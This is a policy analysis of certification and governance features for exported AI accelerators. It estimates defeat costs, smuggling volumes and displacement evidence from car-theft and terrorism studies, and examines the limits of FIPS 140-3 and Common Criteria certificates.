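An adversary can also use chips no certifier has approved. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. These chips would have no governance features unless Huawei chose to add them. The November rule tightened controls on chip factories, but China also makes its own accelerators.

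The price of the best uncertified chip limits what certification can achieve. If an adversary could buy a domestic accelerator for $20,000 that does 40% as much useful work as A, matching one A would cost it $50,000. The adversary would never pay more than that for the same work from a certified chip, so the regime could add at most $20,000 to the $30,000 the adversary would pay for A without governance features. Experts disagree about how close Chinese chips are to this level. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key parts of chipmaking and another that some domestic chips are approaching recent Western designs. He also cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the rival's own chip industry, which would lower this limit over time.

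Defeating a certified chip is only one way for an adversary to get computing power, so the cheapest way sets the limit. Suppose that in the earlier three-chip example, B's vendor has hardened its chip so that the lowest defeat cost on the list is $1,500. If an adversary can rent the same computing power through a front company for $300 more per chip than an honest customer pays, the regime's strength is $300, and hardening the three chips further would not raise it.

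A defender can accept this and still argue that the weakest product matters. When an adversary rents chips, the operator can see who is logging in and cut them off, and a military user may not want its work on somebody else's machines. Governments can also close some of these routes faster than vendors can replace chips. BIS restricted rentals with one rule, while a weak chip may stay in service for years. As the easier routes close, more adversaries will turn to the weakest certified chip. That is a good reason to fix weak chips early, but a defender who argues this also concedes that the weakest chip sets only an upper limit on the regime's strength, because the regime is weaker than that chip while an easier route stays open.

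### When a defeat leads to detection

Burga argues that it is hard to cheat a location check unnoticed. Taking a chip offline is fairly easy, but officials can then concentrate on the chips that have gone offline. Sending false locations would be more useful to a smuggler, but it may require extracting a separate secret key from each chip and forging precisely timed replies for thousands of them. Burga thinks this may be feasible only for openly hostile states.

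If an attack gives the buyer away, the cost of being caught belongs in the defeat cost:

defeat cost = m + F/N + q × L

Here q is the chance that officials trace the diversion to the buyer, and L is what the buyer then loses per diverted chip. Suppose a cloud company diverts 1,000 chips and would lose $20 million in future profits if BIS cut off its supply. L is then $20,000, and if q is 30%, the risk of detection adds an expected $6,000 per chip to the cost of diversion. If defeating the chip costs $400, the added cost is 15 times that of the attack. Even a weak feature could deter this company, provided that every cheap attack on it stopped the chip from reporting.

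Location checks depend on someone following up when a result looks wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found ping-based checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best approach would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, likewise suggests using pings first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video walkthrough if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and someone cheating could now generate the footage with AI. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply with its own checks.

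Defenders of the weakest-product claim have three replies. The simplest is that a front company has little to lose. If replacing a front costs $5,000 and each front handles 100 chips, even certain detection adds only $50 per chip. Detection may also come too late. Avellar notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so a shipment could disappear before anyone expected its first response. Investigators might then find an empty office, with the chips already in China. Finally, detection can expose a smuggling route and slow the next shipment, but it does little to deter a buyer that never planned to order again.

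False alarms would weaken detection further. Suppose 100,000 chips report every month, 1% of the honest ones fall silent for ordinary reasons such as repairs, and smugglers have diverted 200. Officials would see about 1,200 silent chips, and only one in six would have been diverted. A whole site going silent would stand out, but a smuggler could remove a few chips at a time. BIS has few people to investigate. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar expects this would not fully make up its shortage of resources. BIS also might not see every alarm. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, says location data would go to companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A vendor might therefore have to decide whether a good customer's silent chips were suspicious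 enough to report.

The more serious reply concerns attacks that cause no missed responses for anyone to investigate, such as using a chip's stolen key to answer the server from another device. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with physical access might be able to extract such keys. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

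Detection can therefore change which chip is the weakest. Suppose chip X costs $400 to silence and $5,000 to impersonate, while chip Y costs $1,000 for either. Suppose also that getting caught adds an average of $6,000 per chip to the cost of silencing, while impersonation goes unnoticed. Impersonation is then the cheaper attack on both chips, at $5,000 for X and $1,000 for Y. A regulator who ignored the cost of getting caught would worry about X, but the adversary would choose Y. The lowest cost still sets the limit, as long as it includes the cost of getting caught.

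### Attacks that work on one chip at a time

Ansari makes the clearest case that physical attacks won't undermine a large regime. Commercial cheats would mostly look for flaws in a chip's firmware or licence checks, and Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as running only vendor-signed firmware, can in principle handle these attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could attack the hardware itself, but only selectively. States with specialist laboratories could open chips and read or alter their circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one.

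Suppose a laboratory has ten workstations, each of which can free one chip per day, at a cost of $3,000 per chip. Freeing 10,000 chips would take 1,000 working days, or about four years. The total cost of $30 million might not deter a state that had already spent $300 million on the chips, but many of them would be out of date before anyone could use them. An intelligence agency that wanted only 100 chips could have them in two weeks. How well the time and cost of freeing each chip protect a regime therefore depends on how many chips the adversary needs, and how soon.

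Ansari concludes that protection against states needn't be perfect as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites for signs of diversion. Tamper evidence suits a treaty whose members let inspectors examine their chips. It helps much less with smuggled chips, because a state has no reason to show those to anyone. For smuggled chips, a seal that records tampering protects the regime only if it also destroys something the chip needs to work.

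The argument is also weaker against a reusable defeat, which may require a laboratory to open only a few chips. If every chip holds its own secret key, reading one key lets an attacker free or impersonate only that chip. But if all chips of a model share a secret or a mistake in their start-up code, one success can defeat them all, and the laboratory work belongs in F instead of m. Suppose it costs $3 million to find such a flaw and $50 per chip to exploit it. Over 10,000 chips, the defeat costs $350 per chip, compared with $3,000 for the chip-by-chip attack, and the attacker avoids the four-year queue.

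Ansari recognises that some attacks scale. He lists flaws in a design's logic among the threats and treats the long series of vulnerabilities in SGX, Intel's system for protecting data inside a processor, as a warning. Vendors can correct some flaws with new firmware. An adversary can refuse the update, but a server that rejects old firmware would treat the chip like a silent one. New firmware can't correct a flaw in circuits or in permanent start-up code.

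For states, Ansari is more worried about someone inserting a weakness during design, manufacture or packaging. This would also be a reusable defeat, expensive to develop but costing almost nothing per chip, because it would affect a whole production run. Most advanced chips come from very few factories, so a single compromise might reach products from several vendors. Their shared supply chain would then set the limit, and no vendor could remove that limit by strengthening its own design.

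Otherwise, differences between products matter more because physical attacks are difficult. If ten certified chips each cost $3,000 to defeat in the laboratory and one of them also has the $350 flaw, that one is much cheaper to defeat than the others. Burga proposes that certified chips should be costly to circumvent, for example by requiring time or money in proportion to the number of chips. That would set a minimum for m, which is the right target, but a certifier can test only for the reusable defeats it knows to look for.

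## Do smugglers and thieves move to the least protected product?

The weakest-product claim predicts that when a vendor makes one chip harder to defeat, adversaries will move to an easier one. Whether they do depends on what they know and what their customers will accept, so cost formulas alone can't settle it. A simple measure of switching is:

s = rise in diversion of other products / fall in diversion of the hardened product

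Suppose smugglers divert 10,000 units of chip A and 2,000 of chip B each year. After A's vendor hardens it, they divert 4,000 of A and 5,000 of B. Diversion of B has risen by 3,000 units and diversion of A has fallen by 6,000, so s is 50%, and total diversion falls from 12,000 to 9,000. If s were 100%, hardening A would leave the total unchanged, as the strict form of the claim implies.

### How much computing power smugglers have taken

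Smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results.

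The first estimate starts from the export side. Epoch added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it because investigators miss many schemes. Its central assumption, influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted computing power.

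The two largest cases in Epoch's estimate are the alleged Super Micro scheme and an apparent gap of 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. In a rough calculation, the midpoints of those ranges plus the smaller cases give about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 80% to account for the accuracy of the reports and dividing by 25% to account for undetected smuggling gives about 610,000, a little above the 530,000 from Epoch's full simulation.

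The second estimate uses sales on the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
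| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two estimates overlap, partly because they use some of the same cases. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave an earlier median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, compared with Epoch's 169,000. The CNAS estimate doesn't independently confirm Epoch's either, because Epoch borrowed parts of the CNAS model.

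The makeup of the diverted total is more useful than its size for judging whether smugglers switch products, but the evidence on it is limited. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch's list of diversion cases. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips were found in another country, the list's total would fall by almost a third.

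### Which chips they chose

Epoch doesn't break its total down by vendor. Its tables give a chip model for nine of the diversion cases, and all nine involve Nvidia products. Testing whether smugglers prefer Nvidia would require comparing Nvidia's share of smuggled computing power with its share of the computing power vendors sell to outside customers, excluding the accelerators that Google and Amazon keep for themselves.

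A list of smuggling cases that all involve Nvidia chips is weak evidence that smugglers prefer them. If Nvidia made 90% of the accelerators sold to outside customers (an invented figure) and smugglers took whatever was available, the chance that nine independent cases would all involve Nvidia would be 0.9⁹, or 39%. With a market share of 80%, it would be 13%. Proven orders for AMD accelerators would be more informative than another Nvidia case, because they would show that some buyers can use a different vendor's chips.

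Smugglers' choices among Nvidia's own generations are clearer. According to Epoch, the B200, a Blackwell chip, makes up about half of the allegedly diverted chips. Each B200 is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so B200s supply about 70% of their computing power. Epoch cites a Financial Times investigation that found the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available model in China in mid-2025. Demand therefore led smugglers to the newest chip. If newer chips also have stronger governance features, as Nvidia's tool reportedly does for Blackwell, smugglers who follow demand will move away from the least protected product.

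There is also some evidence that buyers change products when a source closes. Nvidia had designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with US export rules, and Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July, and in Epoch's breakdown 55% of those chips were B200s. When the restriction ended, demand on the grey market seemed to fall. Some buyers had apparently replaced a legal chip with a smuggled one, but both came from Nvidia and ran the same software. The episode doesn't show that buyers would accept an AMD chip, or an older one, if it were easier to unlock.

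Another comparison would be between companies that build servers around the same Nvidia chips, since some may check their customers more carefully than others. If smugglers look for the least careful seller, that company's share of smuggled servers should exceed its share of legal sales. The Financial Times found Super Micro products popular on the black market and also mentioned Dell and Asus, but it gave no proportions, so Super Micro's prominence could just reflect how many servers it sells.

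Resale prices suggest how much defeat costs would have to differ before smugglers changed their plans. In one of Epoch's cases, about 2,000 chips with an original price of some $50 million resold for $103 million, a mark-up of about $26,500 per chip. In another, 4,800 chips originally priced at $180 million resold for $230 million, a mark-up of about $10,400 per chip. Smugglers had to cover shipping and other expenses from these mark-ups. A defeat cost of $400, like chip B's in the earlier three-chip example, would hardly affect either deal. A defeat cost of $7,000, like chip A's, would take two-thirds of the smaller mark-up, giving a smuggler good reason to switch to B if it sold for a similar margin.

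But none of these smugglers had to make that choice, because the chips carried no mandatory governance features. The record shows which chips buyers want when unlocking costs nothing, but not how they would respond if one chip cost more to unlock than another. CNAS gives reasons to expect strong preferences. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 and with known hardware, only two were trained on Chinese chips. However, that comparison is between American and Chinese chips, so it is little evidence of how buyers would choose between Nvidia and AMD.

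### Dutch car thieves and the engine immobiliser

Car theft offers better evidence on how offenders respond to protection, because protected and unprotected cars are parked on the same street. An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key, which prevents hot-wiring. A 1995 European Union directive made immobilisers compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998.

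van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, examined Dutch records of stolen cars from 1995 to 2008, covering 24 models. Carmakers had made the device standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998. The two economists could therefore compare protected and unprotected cars while allowing for the car's model, its age, its year of manufacture and the calendar year. In simplified form, their equation is:

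ln(theft rate) = β × protected + δ × exposed + other effects

Here "protected" is the share of cars that came with the device as standard. "Exposed" equals one for unprotected cars once a protected version of the same model was on sale, so δ measures how much theft shifted to the older cars.

They found β = −0.46 and δ = 0.26, and read these logarithms as percentages, which is only an approximation. An exact conversion puts the theft rate of protected cars 37% below that of unprotected cars before the change, and the rise in the theft rate of exposed cars at 30%. The 30% estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant at the 5% level. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), estimates the reduction after displacement at 40%.

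Switching was therefore partial. van Ours and Vollaard calculate that slightly less than a third of the fall in theft of protected cars shifted to older ones. Their equation measures the 46% fall for protected cars, although they describe it as a fall in overall car theft. The effect on total theft depends on how many unprotected cars remain. Suppose half the cars have the device and both halves would otherwise have had the same theft rate. A 37% fall in one half and a 30% rise in the other would reduce total theft by less than 4%. Total theft would fall by the full 37% only once every car had the device. For accelerators, this suggests that even partial switching could cancel most of the early benefit of a hardened generation while older chips remained plentiful.

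The device protected cheap cars best. In the two cheapest segments of the market, the estimated reduction in theft was about half. For executive cars the estimate was 15%, which van Ours and Vollaard could not distinguish from zero. They cite police investigators who thought the device mainly stopped joyriders and people who wanted a ride home. Some professional thieves stole the key first or took the car away on a truck. A thief with a customer for a particular car had reason to find another way to take it. Similarly, a state that needs the best accelerator might attack a well-protected chip instead of settling for a less protected one.

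Thieves could not see the immobiliser, but they could guess which cars had one. Dutch number plates indicate a car's age, and model changes were easy to recognise. For example, Peugeot replaced the 205, which never had an immobiliser as standard, with the 206 in 1998. Thieves stole fewer of the last unprotected cars than of older ones, perhaps because the last ones looked like protected cars. Smugglers can identify a chip's generation more easily, from its model name.

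Thieves took about ten years to find a way to disable the immobiliser itself, and its average effect hardly weakened in that time. This is encouraging for chip designers, but car thieves don't have access to state laboratories, and a stolen car is worth far less than a shipment of accelerators.

The same economists, van Ours and Vollaard, found less sign of displacement in housing. Since 1999, the Netherlands has required new homes to have burglary-proof doors and windows. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* estimates that the rule cut burglary in new homes by 26%, from 1.1% to 0.8% a year. Burglars also seemed to avoid the older, less protected homes next to the new ones, though the evidence on older homes in general was ambiguous. A burglar who works in one neighbourhood may leave it when many of its houses become hard to break into. Chip smugglers deal with suppliers in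 several countries, so hardening one chip is less likely to protect another sold alongside it.

### Weaknesses that thieves found late

United States law did not require immobilisers, but most manufacturers fitted them. In the 2015 model year, they were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia vehicle series, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' series, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a study of insurance claims.

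Before 2020, however, Hyundai and Kia owners filed theft claims at close to the national average rate. The rate then climbed, which the Highway Loss Data Institute attributes partly to instructional videos on social media. Among the cars the two companies identified as most at risk, it exceeded 37 claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years (one insured vehicle year is one vehicle insured for one year) in some months, while the average for all makes stayed below three. The cars had already been easy to steal, but thieves concentrated on them only after the method became widely known.

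The institute doesn't estimate how much thefts of other makes fell as a result, so these data give no value for s. Some of the extra thefts may have been by people who would not otherwise have stolen a car. Similarly, a published attack on an accelerator could attract new smugglers and change which chip existing smugglers buy.

Even at that stage, some thieves targeted valuable cars, while others targeted cars that were easy to steal. According to IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022), Hyundai and Kia cars from the 2015 to 2019 model years had nearly twice the theft rate of all other makes in 2021 claims, but the newer car with the highest rate of whole-vehicle theft was a powerful Dodge Charger.

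In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a software upgrade that stops a locked car from starting without its key. Over the next two years, the Highway Loss Data Institute compared upgraded cars with eligible cars that hadn't been upgraded, controlling for model, state, driver and month. Upgraded cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. The software may not explain the whole difference, because owners chose whether to get the upgrade, and those who did may also have been more careful about where they parked.

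Theft of non-upgraded cars fell, especially in late 2024, when it should have risen if thieves had simply moved to them. Upgraded cars had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke into them and then failed to start them. Many thieves apparently knew which models were weak but could not tell whether a particular car had the upgrade, or didn't look for the sticker in its window. By the end of 2024, 41% of eligible Hyundais had the upgrade, so a thief who picked one at random would often fail, which may have made the whole model less attractive. Van Ours and Vollaard describe the same effect for hidden security in general, which can protect targets that don't have it.

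Chips would probably benefit less from this uncertainty. A car thief has to take a chance on each car, while a smuggler can buy a few accelerators, test them and then order thousands of the same model.

Thieves continued to steal the weakly protected cars in large numbers. Auto Remarketing's *Vehicle thefts drop 23% in first half of 2025, continuing downward trend* reports that US vehicle theft fell by 23% in that period. The Hyundai Elantra and Sonata still topped the list of stolen models, with 11,329 and 9,154 thefts. These raw counts partly reflect how many of each model are on the road.

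The oldest product is not always the weakest, as thefts of the Chevrolet Camaro show. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Chevrolet Camaro theft losses* (2025) reports that the two latest generations of the car had similar theft rates until the end of 2022. Theft claims for the newer generation, from model year 2016 on, then rose to a peak of 18.3 per 1,000 insured vehicle years in March 2024, nearly 14 times the rate for the older one. The increase was largest at first in Texas and California, and spread to more states in 2024.

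Newer Camaros had been more valuable than older ones for years before they attracted more thieves. The Highway Loss Data Institute tentatively attributes the increase to changes in the electronics, including a push-button start instead of an ordinary key. General Motors later offered new software for the 2020 to 2024 models. An accelerator generation with more sophisticated security could also contain a new flaw, and a regulator might see no unusual diversion until someone found it.

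### When attackers change methods

Terrorists have more freedom than car thieves to change what they do. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of different kinds of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988. They modelled each kind as depending on the recent history of all the others, then tested whether the pattern changed when a government introduced a new policy. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Stronger embassy defences reduced hostage-taking inside seized buildings, but assassinations increased in the long run.

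The switching may have been complete when measured by the number of attacks. William Landes had found far fewer hijackings in the three years after US airports installed detectors in 1973. Enders then found that terrorists replaced the missing hijackings one for one with other complex operations such as kidnappings, according to *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama press release about his work. That would make s about 100%, but the same number of attacks can do different amounts of harm. In a National Science Foundation account of the research, Sandler concluded that attackers who turned from buildings to people may have carried out fewer attacks but caused more deaths and injuries.

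Not every other kind of attack was a substitute for hijacking. Enders and Sandler found that incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings after airports installed metal detectors. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may displace terrorism, but reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

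Terrorists could easily see where the protection was, because airports screened every passenger in plain view. They also had broad aims, such as publicity or concessions, that they could pursue by several methods. An AI developer can likewise get computing power in several ways, by renting it, smuggling chips or buying domestic ones. The study therefore supports the view that closing one route sends adversaries to another. It offers less support for the narrower claim that they would pick the weakest certified chip, because hijackers didn't respond to the detectors by looking for the least secure brand of aircraft.

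Criminologists have usually found less switching than this. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Van Ours and Vollaard cite the review to support their view that displacement is often limited and protection still produces a net benefit. One reason is that offenders tend to use methods they already know, and learning another takes time. This may apply to a smuggler whose suppliers and customers all deal in Nvidia servers. It applies less to a state agency with engineers to spare or a broker who handles whatever a customer orders.

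An average across many ordinary crimes is a poor guide to s for accelerators. A large smuggling ring choosing between two Nvidia generations could switch much more often than Dutch car thieves did, because the products run similar software and the ring can test them. Switching between vendors could be less common, because the customer may have to rewrite software.

### Data that would test the premise for AI chips

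Vendors will probably harden their accelerators at different times, as carmakers did with immobilisers, and researchers could use those differences. For each product and month, they would need the number of chips exported, the number diverted, and an estimate of the defeat cost made before anyone knew which chips smugglers would choose. They could then fit an equation such as:

ln(diversion rate) = β × own defeat cost + γ × rivals' defeat cost + other effects

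The other effects would control for performance, price and changes over time. A negative β would mean that smugglers avoid chips that are harder to defeat, and a positive γ would mean that they turn to a product when its rivals become harder to defeat. Researchers would also have to track overseas rentals and sales of Chinese chips, or they would mistake a move to those routes for a real fall in the supply of computing power.

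Counting diverted chips is the hardest part, because the governance features would distort the count. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 units each of products A and B, and A's feature exposes 80% of them while B's exposes 10%. Officials would find 800 of A and 100 of B, and might conclude that smugglers avoid B, the weaker product. Location checks would help trace known shipments, as CNAS suggests, but they can't be the only measure of diversion.

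Grey-market listings in China can be counted without relying on the features. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces for its 2025 report and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, with stocks that implied about 100,000 H100s. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have. Still, a monthly search that recorded models, quantities and prices could show changes in the mix of models even if the total were wrong.

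Prices would provide a separate check. If smugglers compete with one another, they should pass a higher defeat cost on to buyers. In the three-chip example, A costs $6,600 more to defeat than B, so its mark-up in China should rise by about that much more than B's. If buyers kept paying the higher mark-up, that would show that B is a poor substitute for A. If A disappeared from the listings while listings for B increased, the premise that smugglers move to the least protected product would look much stronger.

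If a flaw in one accelerator became public, it would create a test like the Hyundai and Kia case. Researchers could check whether that chip's share of listings rose in the following months, and whether the shares of other chips fell or new sellers appeared. A flaw known only to a state agency would not change the listings this way, so the test would mostly measure the behavior of commercial smugglers.

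If two rings handle most of the chips, one ring's change of supplier might look like a response to defeat costs, so researchers should count each ring's choice as one decision however many chips it moves. They would also need to start collecting data before any requirement under the Chip Security Act takes effect, to have a record of what smugglers chose when no exported chip carried a governance feature.

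## What a pass-fail certificate does and does not show

The case for pass-fail certification is strongest when the test is accurate and every chip that passes would cost more to defeat than any relevant adversary would spend. A regulator can then ignore differences in strength among certified chips, and it matters less which of them smugglers prefer.

Suppose a chip passes if the one-off cost of developing an attack on it is at least $10 million. Three chips pass and receive identical certificates, but the true costs are $11 million, $30 million and $200 million. An adversary that would spend at most $8 million can't defeat any of them, so against this adversary the regime is as strong as if all three cost $200 million to defeat. The differences matter only if an adversary would spend at least $11 million. The weakest-product claim still holds because the $11 million chip sets the limit,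 but that limit is higher than any relevant adversary would spend.

Whether $10 million is enough depends mainly on scale. A smuggler who diverts N chips and makes a profit of g on each, after paying the repeat cost m, can afford to spend up to N × g on developing the attack. The bar therefore has to exceed N × g for the largest adversary the regulator wants to stop. If g is $10,000, a smuggler with 500 chips could afford $5 million, which is below the bar. One with 5,000 chips could afford $50 million, a realistic sum that is about the same as the mark-up on one of the resales Epoch AI listed. The larger smuggler could profitably attack the $11 million chip or the $30 million one, but not the $200 million one, even though all three would have the same certificate. The regulator would also need a bar for m, in case somebody shares the attack.

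The pass mark also needs a margin for error. If evaluators sometimes overestimate the development cost by a factor of three, a chip with a true cost of $4 million can be rated at $12 million and pass a $10 million mark. To guarantee a true cost of at least $10 million, the regulator would have to set the mark at $30 million, and a chip with a true cost of $11 million would then usually fail.

### What evaluators can miss

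Evaluators who find a cheap attack have shown that a chip is weak, but finding none doesn't show that it is strong, because they may have stopped looking too soon.

Suppose a chip has a flaw that takes skilled people an average of 50 person-weeks to find, and they are equally likely to find it in any week of searching. The chance of missing it after T person-weeks is:

P(miss) = e^(−T/50)

An evaluator who searches for 20 person-weeks would miss the flaw, and so pass the chip, 67% of the time. At $5,000 per person-week, that evaluation costs $100,000. An adversary would spend $250,000 on average to find the same flaw, a fortieth of the $10 million bar, and one with $2.5 million to spend would almost certainly find it.

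This assumes that evaluators and adversaries search for attacks equally well. Evaluators have the vendor's design documents, which an adversary would have to steal or do without. But evaluators mostly look for attacks they know about, and an adversary may have a technique that nobody has published.

Some certification schemes check whether a product meets set requirements, without estimating the cost of an attack. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and encrypts data. The standards agency NIST runs the testing programme jointly with Canada's cyber security centre. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) describes the work as conformance testing. The test rules restate each security requirement as an assertion that must be true of the module. The vendor supplies evidence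 for the assertion, and a laboratory runs set tests to check it.

*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) sets out the standard's four security levels and 11 areas of requirements, which include non-invasive security and the mitigation of other attacks. (A non-invasive attack reads secrets from signals such as a chip's power use, without opening the chip.) A module at a higher level has met stricter requirements, but the level doesn't measure the cost of defeating the module. Two modules at the same level could differ greatly in how much an attacker would have to spend to exploit a weakness that no assertion covers.

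O'Gara and colleagues suggest auditing AI hardware against standards inspired by FIPS. They also think regulators will probably need strong evidence that the hardware's protections are costly to circumvent. Conformance testing would show only that a vendor had included the listed protections. That is useful against careless design, but somebody would still have to attack the chip and estimate the cost of circumventing them.

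### What the certificate covers

Common Criteria (2022) comes closer to measuring defeat cost. It is a framework for evaluating the security of IT products, jointly owned by agencies in 12 countries, and it defines attack potential as the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability. That effort depends on the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation, and on features of the vulnerability such as the length of the window of opportunity. A regulator could use this measure to set a minimum attack potential that chips must withstand, but would have to convert the effort into dollars and work out separately how much of it an attacker must repeat on each chip.

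The best-known Common Criteria grades, the evaluation assurance levels, are easy to misread. Each level is a package of requirements for assurance, which means grounds for confidence that the product meets its stated security requirements. A high level therefore means that evaluators examined the product's security claims thoroughly, but those claims may be narrow.

Those claims appear in a document called the security target, which the vendor normally writes. It describes the part of the product under evaluation, the threats that part should resist and the assumptions about where people will use it. Suppose one vendor submits its whole accelerator board and names the chip's owner as an attacker, while another submits only its start-up firmware and assumes that the machine stands in a guarded data centre. Both could earn certificates, but the guards can't be relied on to stop a smuggler who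 owns the data centre and employs them.

Vendors have had good commercial reasons to assume that attackers are outsiders rather than the chip's owner. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas a governance feature has to treat the user as a possible attacker. A vendor could reuse an existing certificate for confidential computing and accurately call its chip certified, even though nobody had evaluated whether the chip resists attacks by its owner.

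A regulator can reduce this problem by writing a protection profile, a common set of requirements for one type of product. Common Criteria now allows a profile to require exact conformance, which means a security target can draw its requirements only from the profile. This would make certificates easier to compare. But a vendor whose product had better protection than the profile required couldn't claim the extra protection in that security target, so strong and adequate products would look more alike.

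The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the same framework as a standard. Its fifth edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results". An evaluation has meaning only in relation to the properties and methods the evaluators used, and the standard advises purchasers to check whether these fit their needs. This advice suits a bank that wants secure equipment, but the buyer of an accelerator may want the governance feature to fail, and would read the same documents to find out what the evaluators left out.

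A location check also relies on equipment outside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that attackers could interfere with a trusted server's clock so that it reports the wrong response times. A chip's certificate would give no assurance about that server unless the scheme covered it separately. Common Criteria also leaves out staffing, site security and other administrative controls that don't directly concern the product's functions, and it doesn't assess the mathematical strength of encryption algorithms.

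FIPS 140-3 certificates give more detail than a bare pass. NIST's *Caveats* explains that they can carry caveats about a module's conditions or limitations to help users judge the risk. One caveat marks a validation as interim. But a certificate may cover hardware that the laboratory never tested. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* gives the example of two hard drives that differ in capacity. Because capacity doesn't affect security, a parts list is enough to document the difference. An accelerator sold with two memory sizes might reasonably qualify for similar treatment, but a new circuit board might not if it gave an attacker easier access to the chip's connections, so someone has to judge each variant.

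Two Common Criteria certificates issued in the same year may also follow different editions of the standard. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2023) by atsec, a product-testing company, laboratories could start exact-conformance evaluations under the previous edition until the end of 2026. They can combine the new edition with older protection profiles until the end of 2027.

### Who does the testing, and when

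A vendor that wants a FIPS 140-3 validation takes its module to an independent, accredited laboratory. The laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers read the laboratory's report before they issue the certificate. The reviewers can catch missing tests and poor reasoning, but they will struggle to notice an attack that the laboratory didn't think of.

It is unclear how much accredited laboratories differ in practice, but any difference would tend to help weak products, because vendors choose their laboratory. Suppose one laboratory misses a certain kind of flaw 50% of the time and another misses it 80% of the time. If ten vendors each submitted a chip with this flaw and split evenly between the laboratories, an average of 6.5 chips would pass. If all ten suspected a problem and chose the more lenient laboratory, an average of eight would pass. Vendors of strong chips have no reason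 to avoid the stricter laboratory, so its good record would be little evidence about the chips tested elsewhere.

Vendors also choose laboratories for innocent reasons, such as price, speed and familiarity with an earlier version of the chip. Laboratories have a reason to be careful, because NIST can suspend or revoke their accreditation. In April 2024 it added quality errors to the points system it uses for such decisions. The law review article *Intermediaries Revisited* reports that legal scholars usually argue that concern for reputation keeps long-standing certifiers reliable. But reputation works only if people find out about failures. A state agency that broke a certified accelerator would keep quiet, so the laboratory's reputation would not suffer.

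Even an accurate result goes out of date. Equipment gets cheaper, researchers publish new techniques, and a attack that once needed a specialist may become routine. Suppose the development cost of attacks falls by 25% a year. The three chips that cleared the $10 million bar would then drop below it at very different times:

| Development cost when certified | Time until it falls below $10 million |
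|---|---|
| $11 million | 4 months |
| $30 million | 3.8 years |
| $200 million | 10.4 years |

This weakens the best case for a single bar. The chips' margins above the bar determine how long each certificate remains true, even if they don't matter on the day of certification. Accelerators stay in service for years, so a regulator would need to know the margin or set the bar high enough to allow for the decline. To guarantee a cost of $10 million after five years at this rate, a chip would have to start at about $42 million.

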